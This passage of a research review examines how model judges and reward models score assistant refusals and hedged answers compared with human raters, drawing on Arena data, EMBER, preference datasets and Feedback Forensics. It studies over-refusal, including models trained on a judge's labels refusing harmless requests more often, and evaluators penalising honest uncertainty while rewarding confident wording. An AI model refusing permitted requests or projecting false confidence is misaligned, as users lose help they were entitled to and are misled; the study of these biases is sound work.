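In Pasch's account, judges treat an ethical refusal as a sign of good conduct. This fits both a judge's preference for refusals that contain moral criticism and the low score for a flat statement of inability, but length is a simpler possible explanation. Refusals that criticize, advise or propose something are probably longer than those that just decline, and model judges are known to favour longer responses, which the comparison doesn't control for.

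### Reward models and five ways of responding

Reward models score each response separately, so they don't declare ties. Zheng and colleagues gave five of them the same kinds of response that participants had rated in the user study, from full compliance to direct refusal. They chose models that developers had widely used in training from RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models. Two were from the Skywork series, two from the QRM series and one from the Tulu project. They also had GPT-4o score the responses as a model judge, on a scale from −3 to 3.

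The queries were 45 harmless-looking questions that Zheng and colleagues had written, including the 20 they used with participants, and 440 from CASE-Bench that look harmful but become harmless in the right context. Each query appeared three times, once alone, once with a benign motive and once with a malicious motive. Since the models' scores were on different scales, the researchers converted them to standard deviations from each model's average.

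Most of the reward models changed their scores sharply when the user's stated motive was malicious. On the harmless-looking questions, they went from preferring full and partial compliance to preferring direct and explained refusal. Only the stated motive had changed, so this is good evidence that it caused the shift. Participants in the user study had barely reacted to the motive, although they were playing the user who held it. Several reward models ranked direct refusal first in malicious contexts, while participants ranked it last. This difference isn't surprising, because a user who wants to burn evidence of a crime has no reason to welcome a refusal.

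The low scores for partial compliance are harder to justify. Participants preferred it to every other way of holding back, but Zheng and colleagues report that the reward models often ranked it lowest of the four, for both sets of queries and all the motives. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that, on the harmless-looking questions, models moved away from partial compliance only when the motive was malicious. Some models may have scored it well in benign contexts while others did not.

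Partial compliance may score badly because it fails whether the user's motive is benign or malicious. A benign user gets a vague answer to a question that deserved a good one. When the motive is malicious, a reward model that has learned to favour refusals may not score the response as a refusal, since it was written to avoid any sign of declining. Zheng and colleagues did not test either explanation.

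The reward models also disagreed with each other on the queries that look harmful. The larger QRM model and the Tulu model ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. The larger QRM and Skywork models are both built on Google's Gemma 2 27B, so the base model alone cannot explain the difference. QRM's training method alone cannot explain it either, because the smaller QRM model also ranked full compliance lower. Two developers who chose different reward models from the same public ranking could therefore be training their assistants in opposite directions on these queries.

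The standardized scores show which response a model ranked higher, but a gap of one standard deviation could be large or small in the raw scores that training uses. If the raw gap between a direct refusal and partial compliance is tiny, training will hardly change the assistant's behaviour.

### Why judges might be more lenient

Pasch's explanation is the judges' safety training, which fits the contrast between ethical and technical refusals. But the two kinds of refusal are also compared with different kinds of answers. An ordinary answer to a harmful request may itself be harmful, and an ordinary answer to a question about today's news may be invented. A judge could give ethical refusals more wins because it scores the harmful answer lower, without rewarding the refusal itself.

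*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) offers some evidence that the choice of judge matters. Two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, sorted the responses of 21 open models into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Their estimates of how often each model refused harmless prompts had a correlation of 0.99, but their estimates of how often each model complied harmfully had a correlation of only 0.36. For one small Llama model, one judge put the rate of harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%.

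Most disagreements involved responses that gave indirect help or began with a safety warning, and Al Hasan and Biswas think that each judge applied its own safety standards to these cases. They checked 50 disagreements by hand and report that a human agreed with one judge in 47 of them and with the other in 41. These figures cannot both be right, since a human can side with only one of two judges who disagree. The overall pattern does not depend on that check, and it suggests that judges can easily recognize a refusal but differ over how bad the alternative is. A judge with a low threshold for harm would choose refusals more often.

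Neither study shows how safety training affects a judge. Testing that would require giving the same comparisons to two versions of one model that differ only in whether they had harmlessness training, and none of the studies here did this.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) comes closer to a controlled experiment, though on a different question. The researchers labelled 443 pairs of responses once with a rule and once with a model judge, and the two sets of labels disagreed on 93 pairs. They then trained a model on each set of labels, five times. The models trained on the judge's labels refused harmless requests about 5 percentage points more often than those trained on the rule's labels, with a margin of error of less than half a point. The judge's labels therefore caused the extra refusals, which is at least the kind of effect that moderation bias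 would produce. But because the study compared the judge with a rule and not with users, it cannot show that the judge was more lenient towards refusals than people would be. The same language model also judged the pairs and supplied the features that the rule relied on, which may have made the two sets of labels agree more often.

The wording of the judge's instructions, which varies widely between studies, could also matter. Pasch's prompt asked for the better response. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to consider how well a response balanced safety with usefulness, and reserved the lowest score for responses that were "completely inappropriate or harmful". A developer can also instruct a judge to mark refusals down. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to rate responses to harmless prompts from 1, for no refusal, to 5, for a refusal that lectures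 the user or ends the conversation. Training combined this rating with a reward model's score to discourage refusals.

That prompt leaves the judge little room for leniency, because the judge's job is to detect refusals and the developer has already decided how to value them. It shows that a developer can control how a judge treats refusals, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o was lenient when its instruction didn't mention them. A direct test would give one judge the same comparisons under several sets of instructions, some of which mention safety. The test would be inexpensive, but nobody seems to have published one for refusals.

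Length is the only explanation with experimental evidence about judges in general. In the 2023 paper on judging, judges often preferred answers padded with repetitive lists to the originals, although GPT-4 resisted this better than the other judges. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) also lists a preference for longer responses among judges' known biases. Refusals are usually short, so this bias should make judges harsher on them, but Pasch found the opposite for ethical refusals.

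GPT-4o favored long responses less than users did, but this explains little of its greater leniency toward refusals. In Pasch's regression, a response one standard deviation longer won 11 points more often with users, 6 points more often with GPT-4o and 13 or 14 points more often with Llama. A refusal half a standard deviation shorter than the competing answer would therefore lose about 5 points with users and about 3 with GPT-4o. The gap between those losses is a small part of the 20-point difference, and the regression already controls for length. A weaker preference for length should also have made GPT-4o more lenient than users toward technical refusals, but it scored those no better than users did. Llama favored length more than users did, which would make it harsher on shorter refusals.

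Similarity to the prompt is a slightly better possible explanation for the judges' leniency. It barely affected users' votes once length was accounted for, but a one-standard-deviation increase raised the win rate by 3 points with GPT-4o as judge and by 4 with Llama. An ethical refusal that names the topic it is declining would benefit from this. However, the judges' leniency remained even though the regression also controls for similarity.

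The mix of prompts cannot explain the gap by itself, because users and judges saw the same prompts, but what the gap means depends on that mix. In his earlier study, Pasch found that a moderation tool had flagged the prompt in only 30% of the comparisons involving an ethical refusal. GPT-4o preferred ethical refusals in 31% of comparisons. In principle, nearly all of those wins could have come from flagged prompts, and GPT-4o could have preferred refusals of harmless requests as rarely as users did. The true distribution is probably somewhere between that extreme and an even spread, but Pasch did not report the judges' verdicts separately for flagged and unflagged prompts.

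When a user asks how to build a weapon, most developers want a judge to prefer a refusal, even if it annoys the user. If the same judge also prefers refusals when users ask for a harmless joke or a tip for cheating in a video game, training on its verdicts could teach a model to refuse harmless requests. Pasch already had the data to break the judges' verdicts down by flag.

### Judges since 2024

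GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B date from 2024, and developers have replaced them with several generations of newer models. No one appears to have repeated Pasch's comparison with a judge released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether current judges have a moderation bias or how large it is.

Newer work on judges' biases has mostly not examined refusals. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests judges and reward models for 12 biases, including preferences for length, confident wording and flattery, but does not test for a preference for refusals. It finds that even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remain prone to several of the 12. The recent studies that do involve refusals either use judges for other purposes, as the GPT-5-mini study did, or compare a judge's labels with a rule instead of with people's votes.

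The result could plausibly change in either direction. Developers have worked to reduce over-refusal, and a judge that rarely refuses harmless requests might score such refusals lower. Newer judges may also follow their instructions more closely, which would make their scores depend more on the prompt and less on their own training. Repeating the study would take about 50,000 judgements per model, on comparisons that users have already voted on.

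## How people and model judges score hedging and admitted limitations

A hedged answer still answers the question, so the user loses much less than with a refusal. "I'm not sure, but I think most adults can take both" gives the same advice as the plain answer about painkillers, with a warning not to rely on it too much. If the assistant has good reason to be unsure, the warning is useful and deserves some credit, but most of the evaluators that researchers have tested lower the answer's score for it.

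### Hedges in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this pattern in data that developers had already used to train a reward model. To list the phrases that models use to express certainty or doubt, they gave nine models 284 exam questions, with 49 versions of the instructions, and sorted the phrases in the replies. They found 105 hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and 76 strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain".

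Zhou and colleagues marked which texts in four preference datasets contained a hedge or a strengthener, and compared the responses that annotators had chosen with those they had rejected. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners appeared in 2.95% of the rejected texts and 2.72% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues had expected annotators to favour strengtheners, but they conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty and not towards certainty.

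Plain responses beat strengthened ones by 9%, which rules out a preference for expressed certainty. They beat hedged responses by the same margin, so annotators may have disliked any comment on how certain the answer was. Only the 8% gap between hedged and strengthened responses suggests that annotators disliked hedges in particular, and few pairs can have contained one of each because both kinds of phrase are rare.

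The effect is also small. If "9% less often" means nine percentage points, plain responses beat hedged ones by about 54.5% to 45.5%. By comparison, ethical refusals won only 4% of their Arena comparisons with ordinary answers.

Hedged responses may also have been wrong more often. Among the replies to the exam questions, 32% of those with a hedge were right, compared with 53% of those with a strengthener. If the preference data are similar, annotators who cared only about accuracy would have rejected hedged responses more often. Zhou and colleagues did not check which responses in the datasets were right, so they cannot tell whether annotators were rejecting the hedges or the wrong answers. The preferences in one of the four datasets, Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise, may not come from people.

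### Raters who cannot check the facts

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested how assertive wording affects human raters. The researchers had language models write responses that varied in assertiveness, and paid people on Prolific to check them for a list of errors, including factual ones. The raters were less likely to spot factual errors in the assertive responses. Different participants gave the overall scores, so the raters checking for errors cannot have overlooked them to justify a score they had given.

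Time pressure may be part of the reason. Participants earned 60p for each pair of responses they checked for errors. The median participant earned more than £13 an hour, so they spent less than three minutes reading a prompt and two responses and checking both for every type of error on the list. A rater can notice a contradiction in that time but can't look up many claims, and has to judge the rest by how they sound. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), drawing on earlier studies, reports that users also rarely verify answers systematically and that a confident tone can create an "illusion of competence".

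A rater can prefer the confident answer without disliking doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out the order in which an evaluator who knows the right answer should score four kinds of response:

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I),

where r is the score, C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect answer and U is an added expression of uncertainty. A hedge should therefore lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of an incorrect one. Call the loss a and the gain b, and let p be the probability that the answer is right. On average the hedge improves the score if (1 − p)b > pa, which means that p is below b/(a + b). When the loss and gain are equal, a hedge deserves credit whenever the answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

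A rater who can't check an answer has to guess how likely it is to be correct, and people tend to guess too high. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that users overestimated the accuracy of language models that gave their default explanations. A rater who thinks an answer is 90% likely to be correct when the real figure is 40% will mark down a hedge that deserved credit.

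Hedged responses fare worse when raters compare them with a second response. If the two give different answers, the hedge is a reason to think that the hedged answer is the wrong one, so the rater sensibly picks the other. If they give the same answer, the response without the hedge is shorter and just as accurate. The hedged response should win only when both answers are wrong, and a rater who doesn't know the facts can't recognize that case.

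### What users do after reading a hedge

People act on hedges, even if they give hedged answers lower scores. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a trivia game in which an AI agent names the capitals of countries most players know little about. The player either relies on the agent's answer or says they will look it up later.

In one version of the study, 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I think it's", for 106 questions. Nearly 90% relied on the answer after a strengthener (wording that expresses confidence), and about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves after a hedge. They relied on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", about as often as on those with strengtheners, so people seem to take an answer as confident when it doesn't mention certainty.

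Three further versions each had 25 new players, who saw 50 complete answers, half of them wrong, and found out after each one whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up.

- When Marvin hedged only wrong answers and sounded certain only about right ones, players decided correctly 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds they relied on almost none of the hedged answers.
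- When Marvin sounded certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, players were right 76% of the time in those rounds. They reached only 86% in the remaining 30, although Marvin's wording was accurate by then.
- When Marvin hedged five right answers in the first 20 rounds, players were right only 66% of the time in those rounds, but then recovered to 98%.

Needless hedging did temporary damage, while false confidence did lasting damage. Players who had encountered false confidence also relied on 9% of Marvin's hedged answers, all of which were wrong, compared with 3% in the version without full answers. A preference rater compares two responses to one prompt and has no later rounds to find out that a confident answer was wrong, so the rating doesn't reflect the lasting damage from false confidence.

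The game probably overstates how well people use hedges. Zhou and colleagues removed the worst-performing 20% of participants to screen out careless ones, but some of those removed may have been trying and misread the hedges. All the players lived in the United States, and the questions were chosen so that Marvin's wording was almost the only information they had.

Later studies are less encouraging about whether stated uncertainty improves decisions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that showed people an AI's uncertainty at three levels: tokens (words or parts of words), relations within the answer, and the whole answer. Marking uncertain tokens made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect its errors. People may have assumed the unmarked words were reliable, though that is a guess. Marking uncertain relations made people click fewer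 links, search the web less, and report relying on the AI more, but they did not agree with it more often. Marking either relations or whole answers made people less confident in their own final answers.

Numerical confidence has a similar limit. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites research in which confidence scores brought users' trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. If an AI is 70% confident in each of ten answers and three are wrong, its confidence is accurate, but the user still can't tell which three. In the trivia game, Marvin's hedges could raise players to 97% because Marvin hedged on every wrong answer and no right ones.

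*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that users in ordinary conversations see a hedge together with explanations, sources and tone. It adds that conversation records show what users say next but mostly not what they believe or decide. The effect of a hedge outside the laboratory is therefore hard to measure.

### Model judges and inserted hedges

Preference data mix the effect of a hedge with the quality of the answer containing it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) separates the two with EMBER, a benchmark that adds hedges and strengtheners to answers whose correctness is already known. If a judge's verdict changes, the added words must be the cause.

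One part of EMBER uses 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to factual questions. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, once with a hedge and once with a strengthener. The phrases came from the 20 most common of each kind on Zhou and colleagues' lists, and people corrected any unnatural wording. Each judge receives the question, a reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response is correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each judge accepted, first for the plain answers, then with a strengthener, then with a hedge.

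| Judge | GPT-4's correct answers | Bing's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95 / 90 / 48 | 92 / 88 / 67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 95 / 94 / 92 | 95 / 94 / 93 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83 / 78 / 77 | 78 / 75 / 75 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87 / 87 / 89 | 88 / 87 / 87 |
| GPT-4o | 93 / 91 / 74 | 89 / 89 / 82 |

The judges were given the right answer, so they did not need to go by tone. Yet adding a hedge made GPT-4o reject 19% of GPT-4's correct answers that it had accepted in their plain form, and accept less than 1% that it had rejected. A hedge made Llama 3 8B reject almost half of the correct answers. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception, accepting slightly more of GPT-4's answers with a hedge than without.

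The researchers conclude that more capable judges are less affected by these phrases. The two Llama models fit that conclusion, but GPT-4o was affected more than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Some of the rejections may come from hedges that sound like refusals. One of EMBER's samples begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a strict judge could treat that as no answer. Some labels are also debatable. The same sample names the character Rick Lincoln, and EMBER labels it incorrect even though the reference answer is "Rick".

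The same bias against hedging made most judges more accurate when the answers were wrong. Llama 3 8B rejected 47% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 87% when they were hedged, and GPT-4o's rate rose from 82% to 89%.

The other part of EMBER has 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. The judge has to choose the correct one without a reference answer. Either response can be plain, hedged or strengthened. The judges saw every pair in both orders, because some judges favour whichever response comes first. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose correctly.

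| Judge | Both plain | Correct response hedged, wrong one plain | Wrong response hedged, correct one plain | Correct response hedged, wrong one strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77 | 47 | 94 | 52 |
| Llama 3 70B | 89 | 72 | 96 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77 | 58 | 90 | 63 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93 | 86 | 95 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 88 | 96 | 90 |

Here every judge did worse when only the correct response contained a hedge, including GPT-4 Turbo, which lost nearly 7 points. Judges chose correctly slightly more often when the wrong response contained a strengthener (wording that claims certainty) than when it was plain. Overall, they preferred plain answers to strengthened ones and strengthened answers to hedged ones, which is close to the pattern in Zhou and colleagues' preference data.

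When both responses contained a hedge, accuracy changed by less than 4 points for every judge. Llama 3 8B still changed its verdict on 22% of those pairs, though the changes largely cancelled out. Hedges can therefore make a weak judge less consistent even when they don't favour either response.

In a third test, Llama 3 70B compared responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and preferred GPT-4o's in 59% of cases. That fell to 23% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses and changed nothing else.

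The tests of Llama 3 70B suggest that a hedge matters more when a judge has less to go on. GPT-4's correct answers lost 3 points for hedging when the judge had a reference answer, 16 points when it had to pick the correct response without one, and 36 points in the open comparison between models. The last figure overstates the bias, since both responses could be right in that comparison and a plain right answer should beat a hedged one, but the size of the increase is hard to explain by that alone. Changing the judges' prompts helped in some cases but did not remove the problem.

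### Reward models

Reward models normally score responses without a reference answer, so if this pattern holds, they should be among the evaluators most affected by hedges. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenAssistant's reward model, trained on the same four datasets. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.9 between the reward model's scores for plain and hedged statements implies that annotators would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. They had chosen it only a little more than half the time. If the gap is genuine, the reward model turned a slight human preference into an almost absolute one. But Zhou and colleagues scored fragments such as "I think it's", with no answer, in reply to questions like "What is the capital of X?", so the scores may partly reflect how odd the fragments looked.

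In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). They appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each complete response and, in most tests, told the reward model that the assistant had to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. They picked the numbers at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, so the numbers contained no information about quality.

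Leng and colleagues then had the reward models score identical responses, once with a high number attached and once with a low one. The models consistently preferred the high number, whether the response was chosen or rejected. When the chosen responses had low numbers and the rejected ones had high numbers, the models preferred many more of the rejected responses than before. One of the models tested was trained with direct preference optimization, and its score for a response comes from how much more likely it makes that response than its reference model does.

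Preferring high confidence on a good response is reasonable, so the evidence of bias is the preference for high confidence on rejected responses. But a rejected response is not always wrong, because RewardBench covers chat and safety as well as reasoning, and a dull reply to a chat message isn't false. The instruction about confidence also seems to have strengthened the effect. When Leng and colleagues removed it and left only the confidence scores, the models still preferred high confidence, but less strongly.

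Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers, which makes it possible to tell when a hedge deserves credit. They tested five reward models on four sets of questions covering school mathematics, exam subjects, general knowledge and mixed reasoning tasks. Each answer appeared in two versions, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". In a separate test, they added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the end of answers and checked whether the version each model scored highest matched that model's own accuracy on the question. Ranges in the table cover the four sets of questions.

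| Reward model | Loss of accuracy when the correct answer has a hedge | Prefers a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong answer | Prefers a hedged correct answer to a plain wrong answer | Correlation between preferred confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9 points | 27–39% | 32–46% | 0.00 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 31 points | 2–10% | 24–32% | 0.07 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23 points | 3–24% | 47–63% | 0.18 |
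| Allen AI Llama 8B | 23 points | 6–63% | 35–78% | 0.27 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27 points | 1–10% | 27–67% | 0.35 |

Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The Skywork Llama model, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking when Fein and colleagues wrote their paper, preferred the correct answer about 73% of the time when both answers were plain and about 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, when the correct one contained a hedge.

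The results for wrong answers are the clearest evidence of bias. An evaluator that can identify an answer as wrong should prefer the hedged version, and one that can't has little reason to be certain either way. Yet most of the models preferred the unhedged wrong answer in a large majority of cases. The smallest and the Llama-based Skywork models chose the hedged version at most about 10% of the time.

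OpenAssistant's model, which Zhou and colleagues had tested in 2024, penalized hedges the least of the five. On questions that it got right with plain answers, it preferred the plain version of the correct answer to the hedged one in 64–79% of cases, far from the near-certainty suggested by its scores for fragments. Its accuracy fell only slightly when hedges were added, partly because it was already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose. But it also preferred hedged wrong answers more often than the Skywork models did, and that measure doesn't depend on accuracy in the same way. Reward models have become much better since 2023 at finding the correct answer, but there is no sign here that they have become more tolerant of hedges.

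The penalty could also be due to length, because the hedged version has about eight more words. In the same paper, Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models penalize wordy answers, apparently because their developers had trained them not to favour length. A control with the same number of extra words but no uncertainty would show how much of the penalty is due to the hedge.

The Allen AI model did not follow this pattern on the general-knowledge questions, where the wrong answers are unusually plausible. It preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time. When it had ranked the correct answer below a wrong one, it preferred the hedged version of the correct answer 76% of the time, and when it had ranked the answers correctly, it preferred the plain version 85% of the time. It therefore favoured hedges where its own rankings were wrong, as a well-calibrated evaluator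 should. It did not do this on school mathematics.

The last column of the table is also evidence against a blanket bias. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model preferred "high" confidence exactly where it could identify the correct answer. The highest correlation among the five models was 0.35, and the OpenAssistant model had none, so even the better reward models' preference for "high" confidence is only weakly related to whether they can identify the correct answer. Leng and colleagues and Fein and colleagues both propose ways to reduce the bias.

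### Agreement, exceptions and newer judges

GPT-4o was far more lenient than Arena users toward ethical refusals, but no similar gap appears for hedging. The closest available comparison is on the Arena's technical disclaimers, many of which are hedged answers. Neither of Pasch's judges was clearly more lenient than users toward these or toward technical refusals. In the preference datasets, annotators chose hedged responses slightly less often than plain ones, and in EMBER's paired test every judge did the same.

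A likely reason is that model judges learned from people. Safety training may explain their leniency toward ethical refusals, but the preference data used to train the same assistants contain a mild penalty for hedges and no obvious reward for them. An assistant used as a judge could easily apply the same penalty. None of these studies tested this explanation.

The best evidence against a bias shared by people and model judges comes from EMBER's test with people. Nine annotators judged 100 of the factual answers with the reference answer in view, three annotators for each of the plain, strengthened and hedged versions. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. Over the full set of right and wrong answers, hedges lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 points. The people were clearly fairer to hedges than GPT-4o, but 100 answers are too few to show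 whether they were also fairer than Llama 3 70B, which lost only about 1 point.

This result fits the idea that raters rely on tone when they can't check the facts. People who can compare an answer with a reference don't need to judge it by tone and seem to ignore it, but most preference data come from people without a reference. The annotators in this test were also asked whether an answer was correct, not which of two they preferred. Someone could accept a hedged answer as correct and still prefer the same answer without the hedge.

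Newer judges may behave differently. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares judges that reason at length before giving a verdict with the same models answering directly, and finds that reasoning made them more robust to every bias tested. These biases included a preference for longer responses and for majority opinions, but the paper didn't test for a dislike of hedges. Reasoning might reduce that bias too, since a judge that works out the answer itself has something like a reference to compare responses with.

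*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) shows that model judges still react to surface cues. The judges gave answers lower scores when researchers added markers, such as an appeal to authority, and changed nothing else. Three computer science graduates rated 250 pairs of original and altered answers for each of four kinds of marker and found the two versions equivalent, which supports the view that the lower scores were a bias. The markers did not include hedges. The 2026 study of 12 judge biases described earlier covers confident wording, but the biases it found in strong models may not include that one.

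Instructing judges to credit uncertainty could change the result. As a check on their own method, Fein and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate from 1 to 10 how much uncertainty responses expressed, which suggests that a recent judge can recognize hedges when asked to look for them. But a judge that rewarded every hedge would be as poorly calibrated as one that punished them, so it should credit only hedges on answers that are likely to be wrong. That is harder, because the judge must also estimate whether the answer is right.

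## Measuring these preferences with principles extracted from the labels

Most of the studies above chose a kind of response, such as a refusal or a hedge, and then measured how evaluators scored it. This approach can only find preferences that someone thought to look for, and it doesn't show how much refusals or hedges matter compared with the other things that decide a vote, such as length. Some researchers instead start with a set of votes and look for plain-language rules, called extracted principles, that predict which response won.

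### From votes to principles

Findeis and colleagues call their version of this Inverse Constitutional AI. Constitutional AI goes from written principles to labels. In the inverse problem the labels already exist, and the aim is to find a short list of principles, c, that best lets a language model M reproduce them:

maximize agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with no more than n principles in c,

where p_o stands for the original labels and p_M(c) for the labels that the model gives when it follows the list. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match. The procedure has five steps.

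1. **Generate.** A language model reads one labelled pair at a time and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. **Cluster.** A second model converts each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups the principles whose numbers are similar.
3. **Deduplicate.** The program keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
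4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs in the dataset, voting for the first response, the second response or "not relevant". The program compares these votes with the labels.
5. **Filter.** The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the labels, along with any that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

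Suppose a voter preferred the plain answer about painkillers to the ethical refusal. In the first step, a model might propose "select the response that answers the question" and, because the plain answer is shorter, "select the shorter response". The fourth step is meant to remove coincidental principles like the second, which should fail on other pairs.

Findeis and colleagues tested the procedure on small artificial datasets built from known rules, such as a preference for cats over dogs, and it often extracted principles close to those rules. Real votes are harder to test because a language model already shares many human preferences. On AlpacaEval, a set of human-labelled pairs, GPT-4o reproduced the labels about as well without the extracted principles as with them, so its agreement is little evidence that the principles are right. The researchers therefore reversed all the labels and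 extracted principles from the reversed set. On the full dataset, these principles raised agreement with the reversed labels from 34% to 61%. They contained some information about the labels but left much unexplained, and a different list might have done equally well.

### The strength of a trait

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pipeline to measure how strongly a set of votes favours particular traits. The toolkit can extract its own principles, but for most experiments the researchers wrote a fixed list of 40 traits so they could compare datasets. The list includes "refuses to answer the question", "acknowledges own limitations or uncertainty more", "makes more confident statements" and "includes more ethical considerations". The latest version of the paper also covers models released in 2026.

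For each pair of responses and each trait, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marks which response shows more of the trait, or that the trait applies to both or neither. The toolkit then compares these marks with the votes. The first of its two measures is relevance, the share of pairs in which the model picked out one response. The second is Cohen's kappa, or agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

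where p_o is now the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Gemini sees the two responses in random order, so it would match the vote half the time by luck, and Findeis and colleagues set p_e to 0.5. Kappa then simplifies to 2p_o − 1. Strength is the product of the two measures:

strength = κ × relevance.

It runs from −1 to 1, and it is positive when voters tend to choose the response with more of the trait.

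The table gives the results for 10,000 English conversations that Arena users voted on between June and August 2024. The last column converts kappa back into the percentage of votes that went to the response with more of the trait, among pairs where the responses differed.

| Trait | Strength (95% interval) | Kappa | Relevance | Votes for the response with more of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confident statements | +0.10 (0.08 to 0.11) | 0.23 | 43% | 62% |
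| More ethical considerations | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.00) | −0.02 | 19% | 49% |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty | −0.05 (−0.06 to −0.04) | −0.18 | 27% | 41% |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 (−0.05 to −0.04) | −0.75 | 7% | 13% |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 (−0.08 to −0.06) | −0.66 | 11% | 17% |

Refusing and acknowledging uncertainty have the same strength, but voters disliked refusals much more. When only one response refused, it won about one vote in eight, in line with the low win rates Pasch found. A response that acknowledged more uncertainty than the other won about four votes in ten. The strengths are equal because refusals are much rarer than admissions of uncertainty.

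A small strength can therefore be misleading. Suppose a trait separates the responses in 10% of pairs and has a kappa of −0.5. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, voters choose the response with the trait in 250 of the 1,000 relevant pairs and reject it in 750, so the strength is −0.5 × 0.10 = −0.05. Another trait separates the responses in 80% of pairs, and voters choose the response with it in 3,750 of those pairs and reject it in 4,250. Its strength is also −0.05, though voters are almost indifferent to it. The strengths match because each trait loses 500 more votes than it wins, and strength is that margin divided by the total number of pairs.

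Strength is therefore a good measure of how much a trait matters across a whole dataset, but a poor measure of how evaluators react to the trait when it appears. Findeis and colleagues defend the weighting by noting that without it, "is more offensive" would become the most favoured trait in the Arena data, with a kappa of 0.74, although it applies to only 70 of the 10,000 comparisons. For refusals and hedges, though, the reaction matters most, so kappa and relevance are more informative when read separately.

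The reactions also vary between datasets. In PRISM, which focuses on controversial and value-laden topics, raters chose the response that refused about 34% of the time and the one that acknowledged more uncertainty 48% of the time. They preferred the response with more ethical considerations 64% of the time, while Arena users were indifferent. PRISM's raters evidently don't object to moral content itself, and they may dislike ethical refusals mainly because they don't get an answer.

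### Experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo

Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo labelled each pair in MultiPref, so people and a model judge can be compared directly. Findeis and colleagues measured the strength of every trait in each of the five sets of labels, but they published these figures only for the five traits on which the sets differed most, all of which concern length or style.

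On those traits, everyone's preferences ran in the same direction but were usually weakest among experts and strongest in GPT-4-Turbo. The preference for longer responses had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in the two expert sets, 0.37 in both non-expert sets and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo, with intervals of about 0.02 either way. The gap between experts and the others is larger than these intervals, but the gap between GPT-4-Turbo and the non-experts is not. GPT-4-Turbo differed clearly from all the human raters in its preference for formal language and for bold and italic text. Findeis and colleagues suggest that model judges may follow simpler rules of thumb than people do.

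The published figures don't show whether the differences on refusals, uncertainty, confidence and ethical considerations exceed the confidence intervals, because they give only the result for all the human votes combined. The differences on these four traits can be at most 0.06, the size of the fifth-largest difference. A difference of 0.06 would lie well outside the intervals, but a difference of 0.01 would not.

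We can learn little about rare traits from that ceiling. The last column of the table below gives the range of how often GPT-4-Turbo could have chosen the response with more of the trait without exceeding the ceiling. The ends of the range are the human percentage plus and minus 0.06 / (2 × relevance).

| Trait | Strength, all human votes (95% interval) | Relevance | People chose the response with more of it | GPT-4-Turbo could have chosen it |
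|---|---|---|---|---|
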